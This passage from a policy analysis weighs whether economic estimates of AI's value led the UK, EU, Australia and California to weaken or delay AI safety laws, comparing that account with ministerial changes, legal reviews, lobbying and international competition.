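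| UK: £400bn | Public First, for Google | Yearly gain from AI by 2030 | Full calculation is not public | Setting the agenda | Ministers accepted a plan for growth and adoption |
| UK: £120bn | Government officials, from OECD research | Yearly gain from AI in 2030 | Counts gains already made by 2024 | Public justification | No frontier AI law |
| UK: £7.5bn | Government officials | Net cost of binding rules over ten years | Gives no value to harm prevented | Formal test | Voluntary principles |
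| US: 75% | David Sacks, from official data | Technology investment's share of growth in one quarter | Does not subtract imports | Public justification | No federal frontier AI law so far |
| EU: €100m–€500m | European Commission, from a study it paid for | Compliance cost of high-risk rules in 2025 | Leaves out human oversight and most quality systems | Formal test | The EU passed the AI Act |
| EU: €31bn | Center for Data Innovation, a think tank | Compliance cost over five years | Treats all AI as high-risk | Lobbying | The EU passed the AI Act anyway |
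| EU: €297m–€433m | European Commission | Savings from loosening the Act, probably yearly | Gives no value to lost protection | Estimate without an impact assessment | The EU delayed the high-risk rules |

Only the four figures for compliance costs or savings estimate the effects of a rule, so only they could have been a proper basis for deciding whether to adopt it. All four leave out the value of preventing harm.

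Britain also provides a rare test of the third condition. Ministers went from quoting £400 billion to quoting £120 billion and still did not introduce a frontier AI bill. If the larger figure had discouraged them from introducing one, the smaller figure should have made it somewhat easier. Perhaps £120 billion is still large enough to worry a minister, but then the precise figure hardly matters, because any forecast that sounded big would have had the same effect.

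Similarly, in Europe, the inflated €31 billion figure did not stop the Act. It is harder to rule out that the figure strengthened the case for changes during the negotiations.

### Measuring growth and risk in a strategy

Another way to look for influence is to measure how much of a government's AI strategy is about growth and how much is about risk. Australia's plan is easy to measure because it has three parts, on capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading its benefits and keeping people safe. The safety part contains one third of the actions (3 of 9) and one third of the pages (9 of 27) across the three parts.

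That is a large share for a plan in which the government abandoned its main proposal for AI safety law. Much of the safety part describes existing laws, voluntary guidance and international meetings. Counting pages or keywords gives a paragraph about voluntary labels the same weight as one about a legal duty, so it measures how a government presents its policy better than how strict the policy is.

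A comparison of many countries could show whether governments whose strategies focus on growth pass weaker rules, but not whether that focus led to the weaker rules. A government that has already chosen light regulation has little to write about rules, so its strategy will be mostly about growth whatever led to the choice. Researchers would need drafts, or strategies from before and after a decision, to tell which came first.

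### What else could explain the decisions

In Australia, a change of ministers fits the timing better than the A$116 billion estimate does. Ed Husic, the industry minister who had pushed for guardrails, lost his job in a factional reshuffle after the May 2025 election. His successor, Tim Ayres, said he would focus on using AI to raise productivity and living standards, Information Age reports. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had also said he wanted to "capitalise on the huge gains on offer, not just set guardrails", according to The Nightly. This was apparently before the Commission published its estimate. Husic has since called for a separate AI law, so he would probably have fought for the guardrails had he stayed.

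Ministers may also have learned more about existing law. Between the guardrails proposal and the plan, the Australian Treasury reviewed consumer law and the medicines regulator reviewed the rules for medical devices. Both found that existing law mostly covered AI and needed only limited changes. The plan cites both reviews. Unlike a GDP forecast, they bear directly on whether Australia needed guardrails, although neither review was about the risks of the most capable models.

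Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the decisions in every country, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the figures because lobbyists supply some of them. Google paid for Britain's £400 billion estimate. In Australia, the Productivity Commission lists ten business and industry submitters that wanted to delay mandatory rules, and fourteen others, including unions and child-safety groups, that disagreed. The commission sided with the businesses, but it had held a similar view before they wrote to it. One of the ten was the Tech Council, whose estimate the government had quoted when it proposed the guardrails. An industry body can therefore supply a figure without controlling which policy the figure is used to support.

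Capital Brief lists senior figures from Microsoft, OpenAI and the Tech Council among the guests at an event around the time of the Australian plan. Their attendance shows that they had access to people in government, but not that they changed the policy. The evidence from California is a little stronger. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that critics of SB 1047, including Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued that it would "kill California tech". After vetoing the bill, Newsom proposed a group of researchers to advise on future rules, led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs an AI start-up and had opposed the bill. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped several of the requirements companies had disliked. Lobbying can explain why SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but the number of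 companies in California can't, because it was the same both times.

International competition could explain the decisions in several countries at once. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February British ministers were delaying their AI bill to align with his administration, in November the European Commission proposed delaying its high-risk rules, and in December Australia dropped its guardrails. Pressure from Washington, or fear of falling behind the United States and China, is a simpler explanation than three unrelated economic estimates each having the same effect within a year. But the same large companies were lobbying in all three places, so the timing can't distinguish the effect of competition from that of lobbying. California also moved toward regulation in September, although its companies face Chinese competition more directly than Australia's do.

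The Productivity Commission used international comparisons to argue for caution. It thought Australia should usually follow other countries' AI rules, but found no consensus to follow, since places with 49 percent of the OECD's GDP had no AI-specific law. The same table shows that places with the other 51 percent, including the EU, Japan and four American states, had passed such a law, so Australia could have followed either group.

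Weak growth probably made ministers more interested in AI, but it doesn't by itself explain why they changed their minds, because it was already a concern when the government proposed the guardrails. Australian productivity growth in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years. Weak growth may still have led to both the A$116 billion estimate and the decision to drop the guardrails, even if neither caused the other. In December 2024 Chalmers asked the Commission to find reforms that would raise productivity, and a government with that priority was also likely to be wary of new regulation.

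The remaining possibility is that ministers choose figures to fit what they already want to do. This accounts well for the Australian government's use of one large forecast to introduce guardrails and another to promote adoption a year later. It also fits Trump's use of growth to defend a ban on state AI laws that his allies already wanted. But it can't fully explain the Australian case, because the government changed its policy, and something must have changed its view before it looked for a figure to support the new one. The new ministers and the legal reviews are more likely causes than the A$116 billion figure.
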